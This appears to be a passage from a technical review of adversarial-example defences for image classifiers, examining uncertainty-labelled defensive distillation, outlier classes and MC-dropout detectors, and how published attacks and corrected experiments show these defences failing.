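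A network trained with constant outlier labels might match much of the 2017 result, because fixed soft labels alone can make some attacks fail. Papernot and colleagues mention that Warde-Farley and Goodfellow tried label smoothing after reading an early draft of the 2016 distillation paper, and found that it partially resisted the fast gradient sign method. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reports better robustness on MNIST and other datasets against several attacks, including BIM and Carlini-Wagner, without changing the architecture or increasing training time. But such robustness can disappear under a better attack, as Fu and colleagues found, so a network with constant outlier labels might be just as fragile as the 2017 one.

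Another control would use the loss term without an outlier class. As printed, the term has no effect on most images. If the code used the corrected sign, the term would have pushed the correct digit's lead over the other digits towards 40. A lead that large leaves an untargeted attack with almost no gradient towards any wrong digit, which could explain part of the resistance to FGM.

Papernot and McDaniel also didn't compare their network with one trained on high-temperature softmax labels in the same set-up and attacked in the same way. That comparison matters most for choosing between the two kinds of label. The 2016 results for the original defence aren't comparable, because they come from a different network and a version of JSMA that Carlini and Wagner soon fixed.

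A closer control would keep the outlier class but set its label from a single ordinary pass, for example as one minus the first model's highest softmax probability, rescaled so that its average matches that of the dropout labels. Any remaining advantage for the dropout labels would then have to come from the random passes. Without controls like these, the gain over an undefended network can't be credited to the random passes.

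### An earlier outlier class that passed similar tests

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, had trained an outlier class directly on adversarial examples, which made up a third of each training batch. Accuracy on ordinary MNIST images fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network wrongly rejected 0.5% of them. The table shows how it handled adversarial images, which it hardly ever assigned to their original digit.

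| Outlier class trained on | Attack on the network | Detected | Given a wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM, 0.28 per pixel | 99.91% | 0.08% |
| JSMA | JSMA | 83.76% | 16.22% |
| JSMA | FGSM, 0.1 per pixel | 77.16% | 20.8% |
| FGSM | JSMA | 9.63% | 90.37% |

An outlier class trained on FGSM images missed nine tenths of the JSMA images. Training it on JSMA images gave better protection against FGSM, especially when the changes were large. The network also assigned to the JSMA-trained class many of the ordinary digits it would otherwise have misclassified. Grosse and colleagues suggest that JSMA images lie between the digit classes. These findings mildly support Papernot and McDaniel's hope that an outlier class trained on difficult ordinary digits will catch adversarial images. They give less reason to expect it to catch FGSM images, since the network assigned few ordinary digits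 to the class trained on FGSM.

The defence did badly on DREBIN, a dataset of Android apps used for malware detection. Before the classifier was trained with an outlier class, the JSMA attack succeeded on 99.991% of apps by changing an average of 2.3 features. Afterwards it succeeded as often, though it had to change an average of up to 5.8 features.

Grosse and colleagues also ran black-box tests on MNIST, with substitutes trained on the target's own data. Transferred JSMA images fooled the network 2.7% of the time if the substitute had no outlier class and about 6.7% if it had one. Direct attacks succeeded more often, at 16.22%, as expected when a defence does not mask gradients. Grosse and colleagues considered the defence robust to adaptive attackers and reported that the inputs that escaped detection needed 150% larger changes.

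Yet Carlini and Wagner's direct attack beat this defence every time, with changes only about 10% larger than on an unprotected network. When they split the training data between two defended networks, attacks on one fooled the other 98% of the time, with an average change of size 5.3, compared with 5.1 without the defence. On CIFAR-10, the defence increased the size of a direct attack by less than 5%. A defence can evidently pass the black-box test for masking and still give almost no protection if the attacks in the test are weak. Carlini and Wagner had already written about defensive distillation that stopping one sub-optimal attack doesn't imply that a defence will stop others.

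Carlini and Wagner's result doesn't prove that the 2017 variant would be as easy to defeat, since the variant uses different labels and a different loss. But its outlier class is trained only on ordinary images, which provide less information about attacks than the training data for the class they defeated. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) adds that Grosse and colleagues' results came from small models with few classes, and that it is unclear whether the approach scales. The same doubt applies to the 2017 variant, which was tested on one small MNIST network.

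### Later work

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent test or replication of the 2017 variant, or an adaptive attack on it. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) mentions it as a follow-up that addressed numerical instabilities in the original. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes its uncertainty measure and outlier class.

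The closest thing to a successor is the method in *Denoising Autoencoder-based Defensive Distillation as an Adversarial Robustness Algorithm* (Badjie, Cecílio and Casimiro, 2023). They used photographs of German traffic signs and focused mainly on poisoning, in which an attacker slips altered images into the training data. They trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore damaged images, to clean the training set before distillation. They planned to discard images that it couldn't restore well enough.

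Badjie and colleagues say that they measure the first model's uncertainty with dropout, following Papernot and McDaniel, and that the distilled model returns a null value for inputs far from its training data. But they kept softmax labels at $T = 5$ and give no formula for combining these labels with the dropout measurements.

Their attacks, FGSM and an iterative version of it, could change each pixel by at most 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is less than a third of the 8/255 that Xuan and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10. Each iterative step was also 0.01, so the first step alone could reach the limit.

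The distilled model classified 76.09% of the adversarial test images correctly, which Badjie and colleagues describe as incredibly robust. They report no results under the same attacks for an undefended network, or for their method without the autoencoder or without the dropout measurements. Readers therefore cannot tell from the 76.09% what the uncertainty labels contributed, or even whether the whole defence helped.

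Other methods derived from defensive distillation share only some features with the uncertainty-labelled classifier. *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant* (2023) puts a third network between the first model and the distilled one, but still passes on temperature-softened labels. *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) runs the distilled model several times with dropout and averages the outputs before the softmax. It also trains on adversarial examples, and it uses the repeated passes to improve the prediction rather than to measure how much the outputs vary.

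The best recent support for uncertain labels on difficult images comes from *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), which studied student models trained against attacks using a robust teacher's soft labels. Lee and Chung proved for a two-layer network that confident labels on examples the student can't learn make it memorise noise, which eventually harms its robustness. If the teacher is uncertain about those examples, the student memorises less noise and relies on features it can learn. In their experiments, the teacher's predictive entropy on such examples was a strong indicator of the student's robustness. Entropy can be computed from ordinary softmax outputs, so this result doesn't show that stochastic forward passes are needed.

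## The argument that adversarial inputs show up as uncertain outliers

Papernot and McDaniel wanted their distilled model to be uncertain about any input "far from the training manifold", the region where the training images lie. They were relying on an argument that several groups tested in 2017 and 2018. It has four premises:

1. Adversarial inputs lie outside the region that natural inputs occupy.
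2. A well-specified model is uncertain outside that region.
3. Random passes through a network capture this uncertainty.
4. An attacker can't find wrong answers on which the passes agree.

If all four premises hold, a defender can catch adversarial inputs by running each input through a dropout network several times. Extended defensive distillation makes no such passes on new inputs, so it also assumes that a second network can use the variance of the scores on clean training images to learn about inputs unlike any of them.

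### Whether adversarial images are outliers

According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images occupy a thin, curved surface (the manifold) inside the space of all possible images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and choosing them at random gives coloured static. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class, such as cats, vary in only about 20 independent directions.

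Training determines a network's outputs near this surface and leaves them largely unconstrained elsewhere, but the boundaries between classes extend into the empty space around it. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) points out that an image can be far from any boundary along the surface and still be close to one in a direction that leaves the surface.

However, an adversarial image is never far from the natural ones, because the attacker starts from a natural image. Its distance from the surface can't exceed the size of the change, which averages about 2 in the L2 norm for the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST. Li and Gal acknowledged in 2017 that attacks which minimise the change keep images near the surface.

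An image can also leave the surface without becoming adversarial. Random noise moves an image almost entirely off the surface, since the 20 directions along it, out of 3,072, account for less than 1% of the squared length of a typical random change. Yet Gal and Smith (2018) found in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* that noise of up to 0.2 per pixel changed an ordinary digit classifier's answer on 3% of images, while an iterative attack of the same size changed it on 97%. A detector that measured distance from the surface would therefore flag harmless noisy images too. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017) reports that the uncertainty of Bayesian networks on MNIST rose with random noise much as it did under attack.

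Some adversarial images stay on the surface. A natural image that a classifier gets wrong may lie within the attacker's reach of one it gets right, and *Prior Networks* notes that no model can rule this out completely. Gal and Smith cite a clearer case from Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network on 50 million points from two concentric spheres, one for each class. An attack that could only move points along their own sphere still found points that the network misclassified.

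To test whether attacks usually move images off the surface, Gal and Smith built a set of digits whose density they could calculate. They trained an autoencoder to compress each MNIST image into two numbers, defined a smooth distribution over the codes for 0, 1 and 4, and decoded 5,000 samples from it. When they attacked an ordinary classifier with FGM, the density of the images fell on average as the attack progressed, and it was already low while the digits still looked like the originals. This supports the first premise, but the test is easy because the surface has only two dimensions, so almost any change to the pixels moves an image off it.

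Carlini and Wagner found a very different pattern in 2017 when they examined a detector by Feinman and colleagues. The detector gives each image a kernel density score, which is high if similar training images are common:

$$\text{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x) - h(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the class that the network assigns to $x$, $X_t$ is the set of training images of that class, $h$ gives the outputs of the last hidden layer, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. (Carlini and Wagner's printed formula omits the minus sign, which would make the most distant images count most.) The detector caught the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial image scored higher than its original 80% of the time.

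If the attack changes the predicted label from "dog" to "cat", the score compares the altered photograph with training images of cats. So in 80% of cases, the altered image was more typical of the wrong class than the original was of the right one. The first premise could still hold for pixels, because the score uses only the last hidden layer. The logits are weighted sums of that layer's outputs, so an attack that raises the logit for "cat" tends to make those outputs more like the ones a cat photograph produces.

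The finding is still a problem for dropout. If a network applies dropout only before its last layer, the variance of its logits depends on the image only through the second-to-last layer's outputs. An adversarial image whose outputs match those of a typical cat image will have the same logit variance as that cat image, even if its pixels are unusual.

Carlini and Wagner also ran a statistical test for whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. It didn't distinguish adversarial MNIST digits from natural ones in sets of 100, or adversarial CIFAR-10 images from natural ones in sets of up to 10,000. They took this as a sign that statistical tests won't detect adversarial examples without significant changes to the tests. But they used a fast approximation to the full test, and it didn't detect the faint marks that they themselves had found attacks leave in the border pixels of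 MNIST images.

*GeoDetect* (2026) offers newer support for the first premise. It studies vision-language models, which represent each image as a list of numbers called an embedding. In tests on ImageNet photographs with a version of CLIP, adversarial embeddings had more of their squared length in directions that clean embeddings rarely use. The paper's mathematical argument describes an attack that has no target class and shrinks an embedding's components along the most common directions. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead aimed each image at a chosen wrong class, which may be why so many of the altered images ended up among that class's normal examples.

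### A model that can't make confident errors

Gal and Smith proved that a model has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. They count only confident errors as adversarial, so an input that gets an undecided answer doesn't qualify. For two classes, they suggest calling a prediction confident when one class has a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, with $\epsilon = 0.1$.

The first condition requires the model's prediction to stay the same under every transformation that leaves the true label unchanged, such as shifting a digit sideways. This lets one training image stand for all its transformed copies. On the two spheres, a model whose predictions don't change under rotation needs only one training point from each sphere. Without this condition, a model could avoid adversarial examples by giving uncertain predictions for everything except its training images.

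The second condition is that the model's epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, must exceed a threshold everywhere outside small balls around the training images and their transformed copies. The threshold is the entropy of a prediction split between $\epsilon$ and $1 - \epsilon$. The proof then has three steps:

1. Every network in the Bayesian average gives each training image its correct label with probability exactly 1, so the average does too. Because the output is continuous, it stays above $1 - \epsilon$ in some ball around the image. No image in the ball gets the wrong class.
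2. Outside the balls, mutual information is above the threshold. Predictive entropy is at least as large, so the probability of each class must be between $\epsilon$ and $1 - \epsilon$. The model makes no confident predictions there.
3. Every possible image is either inside a ball or outside all of them, so confident errors can't occur.

For $\epsilon = 0.1$ the threshold is 0.325, almost half the two-class maximum of 0.693. If each network in the average assigns probability 1 to one class, at least a tenth of them must predict a different class from the rest.

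A continuous model can't meet the second condition as stated. The model is more than 90% confident just inside the edge of the balls, so at the edge its confidence is at least 90% and its entropy is at most 0.325, but the condition requires entropy above 0.325 there. This is easily fixed by requiring the model to be more uncertain outside the balls than a split of 5% and 95%, and by counting only errors with more than 95% confidence as adversarial. The same proof then works.

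Gal and Smith say they haven't proved that such a model exists. A softmax never outputs exactly 1 with finite logits, and nobody can list all the transformations that preserve a real photograph's label. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average L2 change of only 0.169. An ideal model would also have to become uncertain within roughly that distance of a natural photograph, in every direction that leads to a confident error, while staying confident on new natural photographs.

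Ordinary networks can be confident about inputs that look nothing like natural images. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. The resulting images still looked like noise to people, and they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Since the starting noise varied in all of them, the search probably had to change it very little. Across 18 networks, those whose high-confidence inputs varied in fewer directions tended to be more robust, but even for the most robust networks, these inputs varied in far more directions than natural images do.

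### Whether better Bayesian networks come close

A Bayesian network that approximates the posterior well should do better. Gal and Smith used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that approaches the true posterior if it runs long enough. On their artificial digits, the HMC network's mutual information was high where image density was low, as the second premise requires.

The attack that changed 97% of the ordinary network's answers changed 32% of the HMC network's. That is not much more than the 23% changed by random noise of the same size. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the attack changed 14% of the HMC network's answers and noise changed 10%. However, Gal and Smith computed each gradient from a single sampled network, and such a gradient is a poor estimate of the gradient of the average.

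*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) attacked the average prediction of ten sampled networks at every step. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, PGD reduced an HMC network's accuracy on MNIST from 99.26% to 0.57%, and reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design to 1.10%. There was no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks at smaller limits either. The resistance that Gal and Smith measured therefore probably owed a lot to the weak attack they used.

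These accuracies don't contradict the theorem, which allows a model to be wrong as long as it is uncertain. But rejecting the HMC network's answers from most to least uncertain worked only somewhat better than random rejection on MNIST under PGD, and slightly worse than random rejection on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images.

Gaussian processes provide another test, because with a common choice of settings their uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) attacked Gaussian process classifiers on four two-class tasks and rejected any input whose score or variance fell outside the range that covered 95% of clean inputs. This caught most attacks on a spam filter, though not the Carlini-Wagner attacks. It gave mixed results for telling 1s from 9s, and did poorly for 3s versus 8s and for malware detection. A model's uncertainty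 can grow away from its training data but too slowly to expose small changes.

### Gaps in the uncertainty from dropout

Dropout only approximates the posterior, so a dropout network might not be uncertain about an adversarial image even if an ideal model would be. The best evidence for dropout comes from Smith and Gal's experiment with blended digits. Mutual information rose when they averaged the digits' pixels but not when they averaged their autoencoder codes, a pattern that predictive entropy did not show. If the decoded blends lie on the manifold of natural digits, as Smith and Gal assume, mutual information rose only for the images off the manifold.

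The pixel blends are much cruder than adversarial images, though. Each blend looks obviously odd because it shows two faint digits at once, whereas an adversarial 7 still looks like a 7. An attacker would also choose images that have low uncertainty, and the blends were not chosen that way.

In their second MNIST experiment, Smith and Gal looked for places where the uncertainty fails. They trained an autoencoder that compresses each digit into two numbers, so every point on a flat map corresponds to an image. They decoded points across the map, ran each image through a dropout network and shaded the map by mutual information. Near the training digits, mutual information was low, as they had hoped, even between clusters of different digits, where the images are ambiguous and predictive entropy is high.

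Further out, the map had holes where the network was very confident although the decoded images were essentially nonsense. It confidently classified one shapeless image as a 2. In other large areas far from any training digit, predictive entropy was high but mutual information was low, meaning that the passes gave similar, uncertain predictions. A detector based on mutual information would miss both kinds of area.

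Gal and Smith drew the same kind of map for an HMC network and found no such holes. They used the holes in the dropout map to build an attack that needs no gradients. It queries the network across the map, finds the points with low mutual information, and decodes those furthest from the training data. The attack produces nonsense images instead of altered digits, so it doesn't directly show that altering a 7 can make the network confidently classify it as a 4.

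Smith and Gal suggest that the holes appear because dropout covers only one cluster of plausible weights. Large logits may also contribute, as they did far from the data in tests by Grefsrud and colleagues. Logit variance can be high where the logits are large, so Papernot and McDaniel's measure could have holes in different places.

To address this, Smith and Gal trained several dropout networks from different random starting weights and pooled their passes. Even a small ensemble was more uncertain in some of the regions where a single network was wrongly confident. In Gal and Smith's tests on MNIST, an ensemble of four reduced the success rate of an iterative attack from 37% to 26% when each pixel could change by at most 0.1, and from 91% to 79% when the limit was 0.175.

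That is a modest gain for four times the training. Smith and Gal acknowledge that pooling approximates the posterior well only if the posterior consists of many separate clusters of about equal weight and training is about equally likely to end in any of them. The map also covers only images that the decoder can produce from two numbers. Those images probably lack the fine pixel patterns that attacks add, so a map without holes would be weak evidence of resistance to attack.

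### Confident errors leave little disagreement to measure

An attacker doesn't need a hole to exist in advance, because making a wrong answer confident also lowers the uncertainty. Mutual information $I$ can't exceed predictive entropy. If the averaged prediction gives one of ten classes a probability $m$, its entropy is highest when the other nine share the remainder equally, so

$$I \leq -m \ln m - (1 - m) \ln \frac{1 - m}{9}$$

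Softmax variance has a similar upper limit. If a class's probability averages $\bar{p}_j$ across passes, its variance can't exceed $\bar{p}_j(1 - \bar{p}_j)$, and it reaches that limit only if every pass gives the class a probability of 0 or 1.

| Averaged probability of the top class | Highest possible mutual information | Highest possible softmax variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.79 | 0.072 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.019 |
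| 99% | 0.078 | 0.0020 |
| 99.9% | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

If an attacker raises the averaged probability of a wrong digit from 90% to 99.9%, the highest possible mutual information falls from 0.54 to 0.010 nats, even though the attack's objective has no term for uncertainty. Smith and Gal noted this effect, and also that the averaged prediction can't be confident if the passes disagree strongly.

The bound applies only to the averaged prediction. An attack on the ordinary network, with dropout off, can produce an image that the network classifies confidently but for which the stochastic passes give conflicting predictions. This could explain why adversarial images looked uncertain in some early tests, if the attacks in those tests did not account for the stochastic passes.

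Logit variance has no such limit, because logits can vary widely while every pass stays confident. An advantage of Papernot and McDaniel's measure is therefore that an attacker who makes the average confident doesn't automatically reduce it, though one who knows about the measure could still try to reduce it directly.

For mutual information and softmax variance, the fourth premise therefore means that an attacker can't find a wrong answer that nearly all the passes share. This is close to claiming that the averaged classifier is already robust to confident attacks. There is little reason to expect such robustness, because adversarial images often transfer even between separately trained networks, and the passes of one dropout network share most of their weights. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) reports images that look like their originals, fool Bayesian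 networks and show no unusual uncertainty.

Feng and colleagues argue that a claim to detect adversarial inputs reliably deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to classify them correctly. They cite a 2022 result by Tramèr that a good detector can be turned into a robust classifier, although the conversion takes an impractical amount of computation.

### Learning about unfamiliar inputs from clean ones

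Papernot and McDaniel's distilled model has to learn where to be uncertain from the first model's variance on clean training images. It could not learn this from mutual information in Gal and Smith's ideal case, where every sampled network gives every training image its correct label with probability 1. The stochastic passes would disagree only on inputs outside the training set, where the procedure doesn't measure uncertainty.

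Logit variance could still differ between training images, but those differences needn't indicate how the first model behaves away from its data.

The labels also constrain the distilled model mainly on inputs that resemble natural images. Some border pixels are black in practically every MNIST training image, and if a network's first layer gives every pixel its own weights, a weight on a black pixel gets no gradient. Training therefore leaves the weights on these border pixels near their random starting values. If an attacker brightens those pixels, the effect on the outlier class depends largely on chance, whatever labels the defender used. Papernot and McDaniel's convolutional network avoids this problem in its early layers because it reuses weights across the image, but it can still have directions in which the training images don't vary.

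Gal and Smith considered adding a "don't know" class and rejected the idea. On the spheres, only two radii are valid, so the extra class would have to cover infinitely many others, and no training set can include them all. That alone doesn't make a class unlearnable, since networks learn to recognise 7s from a few thousand examples even though infinitely many 7s are possible. But a network can learn the strokes that 7s share, while inputs that belong in an outlier class may have nothing in common, and an attacker can choose those that least resemble the unusual digits in the training set.

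## Flagging inputs at test time by uncertainty or by softmax confidence

A defender can measure the network's uncertainty on each new input instead of training an outlier class. The network must have dropout, but the method needs no special labels or second model. The detector runs the input through the network $N$ times, as in MC dropout, and rejects it if a measure of the spread, such as softmax variance or mutual information, exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it returns the class with the highest average probability.

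A defender can set the threshold using only clean images. If 1% of clean test images exceed it, the detector will wrongly reject about 1% of similar clean images.

An alternative detector runs the input once with dropout off and rejects it if the ordinary softmax output has high entropy. The random passes need up to $N$ times as much computation, so they are only worth running if they detect attacks that the single softmax output misses.

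In all the tests below, the attacker tries only to change the predicted class and ignores the detector, which is the easiest case for the defender.

### The detector of Feinman and colleagues

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and measured the variance of the softmax outputs. They also computed a kernel density score, which is low if the image has few similar training images in its predicted class. They expected the two measures to detect different adversarial images. If a network labels an altered 7 as a 4, the image may be unlike any real 4, in which case its density score would be low. If it resembles the 4s, it may still be close to the border between the two classes, where they expected uncertainty to be high.

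The attacks targeted only images that the network classified correctly. One version of BIM stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, and the other ran for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. The table shows how often the adversarial image had a higher softmax variance than its original.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopping when the class changes | 99.2% | 83.4% |
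| BIM, continuing past that point | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

Feinman and colleagues concluded that uncertainty reliably indicates adversarial images. This held for most of the attacks they tested, but the longer BIM attack lowered uncertainty on 96% of CIFAR-10 images, so a detector that flags high uncertainty would almost certainly do worse than guessing on those images.

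Their best-known scores come from a logistic regression that weights and combines uncertainty and density, trained on adversarial examples. Its AUC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. The non-adversarial inputs included both clean images and images with random noise.

On CIFAR-10, the AUC for the longer BIM attack was 0.954, even though the attack tended to lower uncertainty. It also lowered density on 98.8% of the images, which probably explains most of the high AUC. If Feinman and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each attack, the regression could also have learned to use low uncertainty as a sign of this attack. In either case, the high AUC isn't evidence that adversarial images have higher uncertainty.

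### Why it matters where the attack stops

The same attack can raise or lower softmax variance, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose there are two classes, and removing neurons raises the winning logit's lead by 2 on half the passes and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The rows differ only in the average lead.

| Average lead | Probability of the leading class | Softmax variance | Logit variance |
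|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% and 12% | 0.145 | 4 |
| 4 | 99.8% and 88% | 0.0034 | 4 |
| 10 | 99.9994% and 99.97% | 0.00000003 | 4 |

If a clean photograph has an average lead of 4, an attack that stops at the decision boundary raises its softmax variance by a factor of about 40. If the attack continues until the wrong class leads by 10, the variance falls to almost zero because every pass gives the same confident wrong answer.

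This fits the difference between the two BIM attacks on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the longer attack reduced uncertainty less often, perhaps because the network was already so confident on clean digits that their softmax variance could not fall much further.

An image at the border between two classes also gets nearly equal probabilities for both in a single ordinary pass. The softmax detector, which needs only that pass, should therefore catch many of the same images as dropout uncertainty. Feinman and colleagues compared thresholds on dropout uncertainty, on density and on their combination, but not on ordinary softmax confidence, so their results can't show whether the 50 passes were worth running.

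### Carlini and Wagner's re-test

In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the dropout detector with 30 passes per image, measured uncertainty as the sum of the class variances, and set the threshold at 0.02. They found that the number of passes made little difference above 20. The benefit of extra passes for Papernot and McDaniel's training labels also levelled off at 20.

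On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of the adversarial examples from FGSM and JSMA, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean images. It caught 75% of the examples from the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner were surprised that it did better on CIFAR-10, where most of the other detectors they tested did worse.

These are good results for a detector built without adversarial examples, but they may depend on how the adversarial images were made. The attack's confidence margin was set to zero, so it stopped just past the decision boundary, where the stochastic passes are most likely to disagree. The attack also targeted the unprotected network, so the images did not have to fool the stochastic passes.

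The re-test supported the uncertainty signal on CIFAR-10 but not the density signal. Feinman and colleagues had found lower density on 92.4% of their Carlini-Wagner images, whereas Carlini and Wagner found higher density on 80% of theirs. The two sets of images differed a lot. Feinman and colleagues used the version of the attack that limits the number of changed pixels, and their changes had an average L2 size of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner minimised the L2 size directly, and their changes averaged only 0.169 against an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

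A detector with a 1% false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 inputs are adversarial. A detector that catches 96% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 96 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If the detection rate is only 75%, an attacker who can submit several images also has a good chance of getting one through.

Two other studies from 2017 reported that dropout uncertainty can help detect adversarial images. Smith and Gal point out that researchers were measuring different things. Li and Gal used the average entropy of the individual passes, which ignores disagreement between them. Rawat and colleagues, in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, used mutual information. They compared four Bayesian methods but, as Feng and colleagues note, tested only the FGSM attack on MNIST.

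### Cats and dogs: softmax entropy against random passes

Smith and Gal (2018) made the most direct comparison between softmax outputs and stochastic forward passes. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with dropout and a new two-class layer, and trained it to tell cats from dogs in photographs. They then ran the network once with dropout off and 20 times with dropout on. Because the weights were the same, any difference in the uncertainty scores would have to come from how they ran the network.

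They attacked the network with FGM, BIM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a variant of BIM that carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. Each attack could change a pixel by at most 5 or 10 levels out of 255. The table gives the AUC for telling adversarial images from ordinary test photographs, both clean and with random noise.

| Attack and limit | Softmax entropy, one pass | Predictive entropy, MC dropout | Mutual information, MC dropout |
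|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| MIM, 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| FGM, 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| BIM, 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| MIM, 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 |
| FGM, 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 |

Mutual information was the only measure that scored clearly above chance. This suggests that random passes add something that softmax outputs lack, but only if the detector measures how much the passes disagree. Against BIM and MIM, averaging the passes and taking the entropy of the result did worse than a single ordinary pass.

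Against FGM, mutual information was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.557. Smith and Gal suspected that the attack's low success rate, 56% at a limit of 5, contributed to this, but the AUC fell to 0.497 when they counted only the images that changed the network's answer.

The comparison also has a weakness. Smith and Gal attacked the network separately with dropout off and with dropout on, so the two entropy columns describe different adversarial images. At a limit of 5, BIM changed the answer on 76% of images with dropout off and on 90% with dropout on. Only predictive entropy and mutual information were measured on the same images.

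### How an AUC falls far below 0.5

An AUC of 0.071 means that when an adversarial image is paired with an ordinary one, the network's prediction is more certain for the adversarial image about 93% of the time. BIM keeps pushing the image towards the wrong class after the predicted class has changed, so the final prediction is often more confident than for an ordinary image.

Because this score is so far below 0.5, reversing the rule to flag the images with the lowest entropy would give an AUC of 0.929, well above the 0.728 for mutual information. However, an attacker could defeat the reversed rule by stopping earlier, when the network is about as confident as it is on an ordinary photograph. The reversed rule would also have an AUC of only 0.574 against FGM.

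The adversarial images had lower entropy than the ordinary ones but higher mutual information, which is odd. Mutual information measures only disagreement between passes, so this can happen only if, on many ordinary images, each pass was undecided but the passes agreed with each other. Smith and Gal suggested that many of the photographs were ambiguous to the network. That would be surprising for a large pre-trained network on photographs of cats and dogs, and the experiment's code suggests another explanation.

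### Errors in the code

Feng and colleagues examined the published code in 2024 and found three problems.

The first error was that the code clipped the noisy photographs to the wrong range. It had already shifted the pixel values, which originally ran from 0 to 255, to centre them on zero. After adding the noise, it clipped every value to between 0 and 1. That is a tiny part of the full range, so the noisy photographs became nearly blank and nearly identical. The dropout passes agreed closely on them, so their mutual information was very low.

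These images made the detector look better than it was, because they counted as ordinary inputs. Suppose that half the ordinary inputs were noisy and that all of these had lower mutual information than any adversarial image. If $a$ is the AUC against clean photographs alone, the overall AUC would be

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot a$$

An overall AUC of 0.728 would then mean that $a$ was only 0.456, slightly worse than guessing. The real effect may have been smaller, but the faulty images alone could explain all of the apparent success.

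The low AUCs for entropy are harder to explain away. Even if every noisy image had higher entropy than every adversarial one, an overall AUC of 0.071 would put the AUC against clean photographs at only 0.142.

Another error involved batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales the values inside a network. During training, it uses the average and spread of the current batch of images. At test time it should use fixed values, but the code left it in training mode. Smith and Gal ran the clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches, so an image's score could depend on which group it belonged to. A deployed detector wouldn't have this information, because its inputs don't arrive sorted into ordinary and adversarial groups.

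The code also applied the softmax twice during the attack. The dropout network already output probabilities, but the attack software treated them as logits and applied another softmax. With two classes, this turns probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1% into 73% and 27%. Feng and colleagues say applying the softmax twice weakens attacks.

The second softmax probably mattered less here than in most experiments. With only two classes, it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, and all three attacks use only the sign of each pixel's gradient. The error would affect them only if the gradient became so small that the computer rounded it to zero. With ten classes, a second softmax also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, so the attack can move in a worse direction.

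### The corrected test

Feng and colleagues fixed the errors and repeated the test with a limit of 10 levels per pixel. They rejected the most uncertain inputs first and plotted accuracy on the rest. If the detector works, accuracy should rise as it rejects more inputs, because it rejects the adversarial images first. Rejecting inputs at random leaves accuracy unchanged.

With ten steps of PGD, accuracy stayed essentially flat as the detector rejected more inputs, so the detector did no better than random rejection. Mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. With 40 steps, accuracy fell as the detector rejected more inputs, so it was removing more clean images than adversarial ones. Both attacks were designed only to change the predicted class.

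Feng and colleagues didn't compute a corrected AUC to replace the 0.728. They plotted only the two dropout measures, so the comparison with single-pass softmax entropy remains uncorrected. But the main evidence that random passes detect attacks that softmax entropy misses was the high score for mutual information, and that advantage disappeared in the corrected test.

### Tests from 2025

Researchers continue to report that dropout uncertainty rises under attack. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to classify simulated images as grenades, landmines, projectiles or rockets. They put dropout at a rate of 0.1 before the last layer and ran each test image through the network 100 times.

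In one example, an image of a grenade had an uncertainty of 0.222 before any attack. As the allowed change to the image grew, FGSM raised the uncertainty to 0.278, then 0.434 and finally 0.555, and the network classified the image as a projectile. PGD made the network classify it as a landmine and raised the uncertainty much further, to 2.454 and then 5.614. The longer BIM attack had the opposite effect on softmax variance on CIFAR-10.

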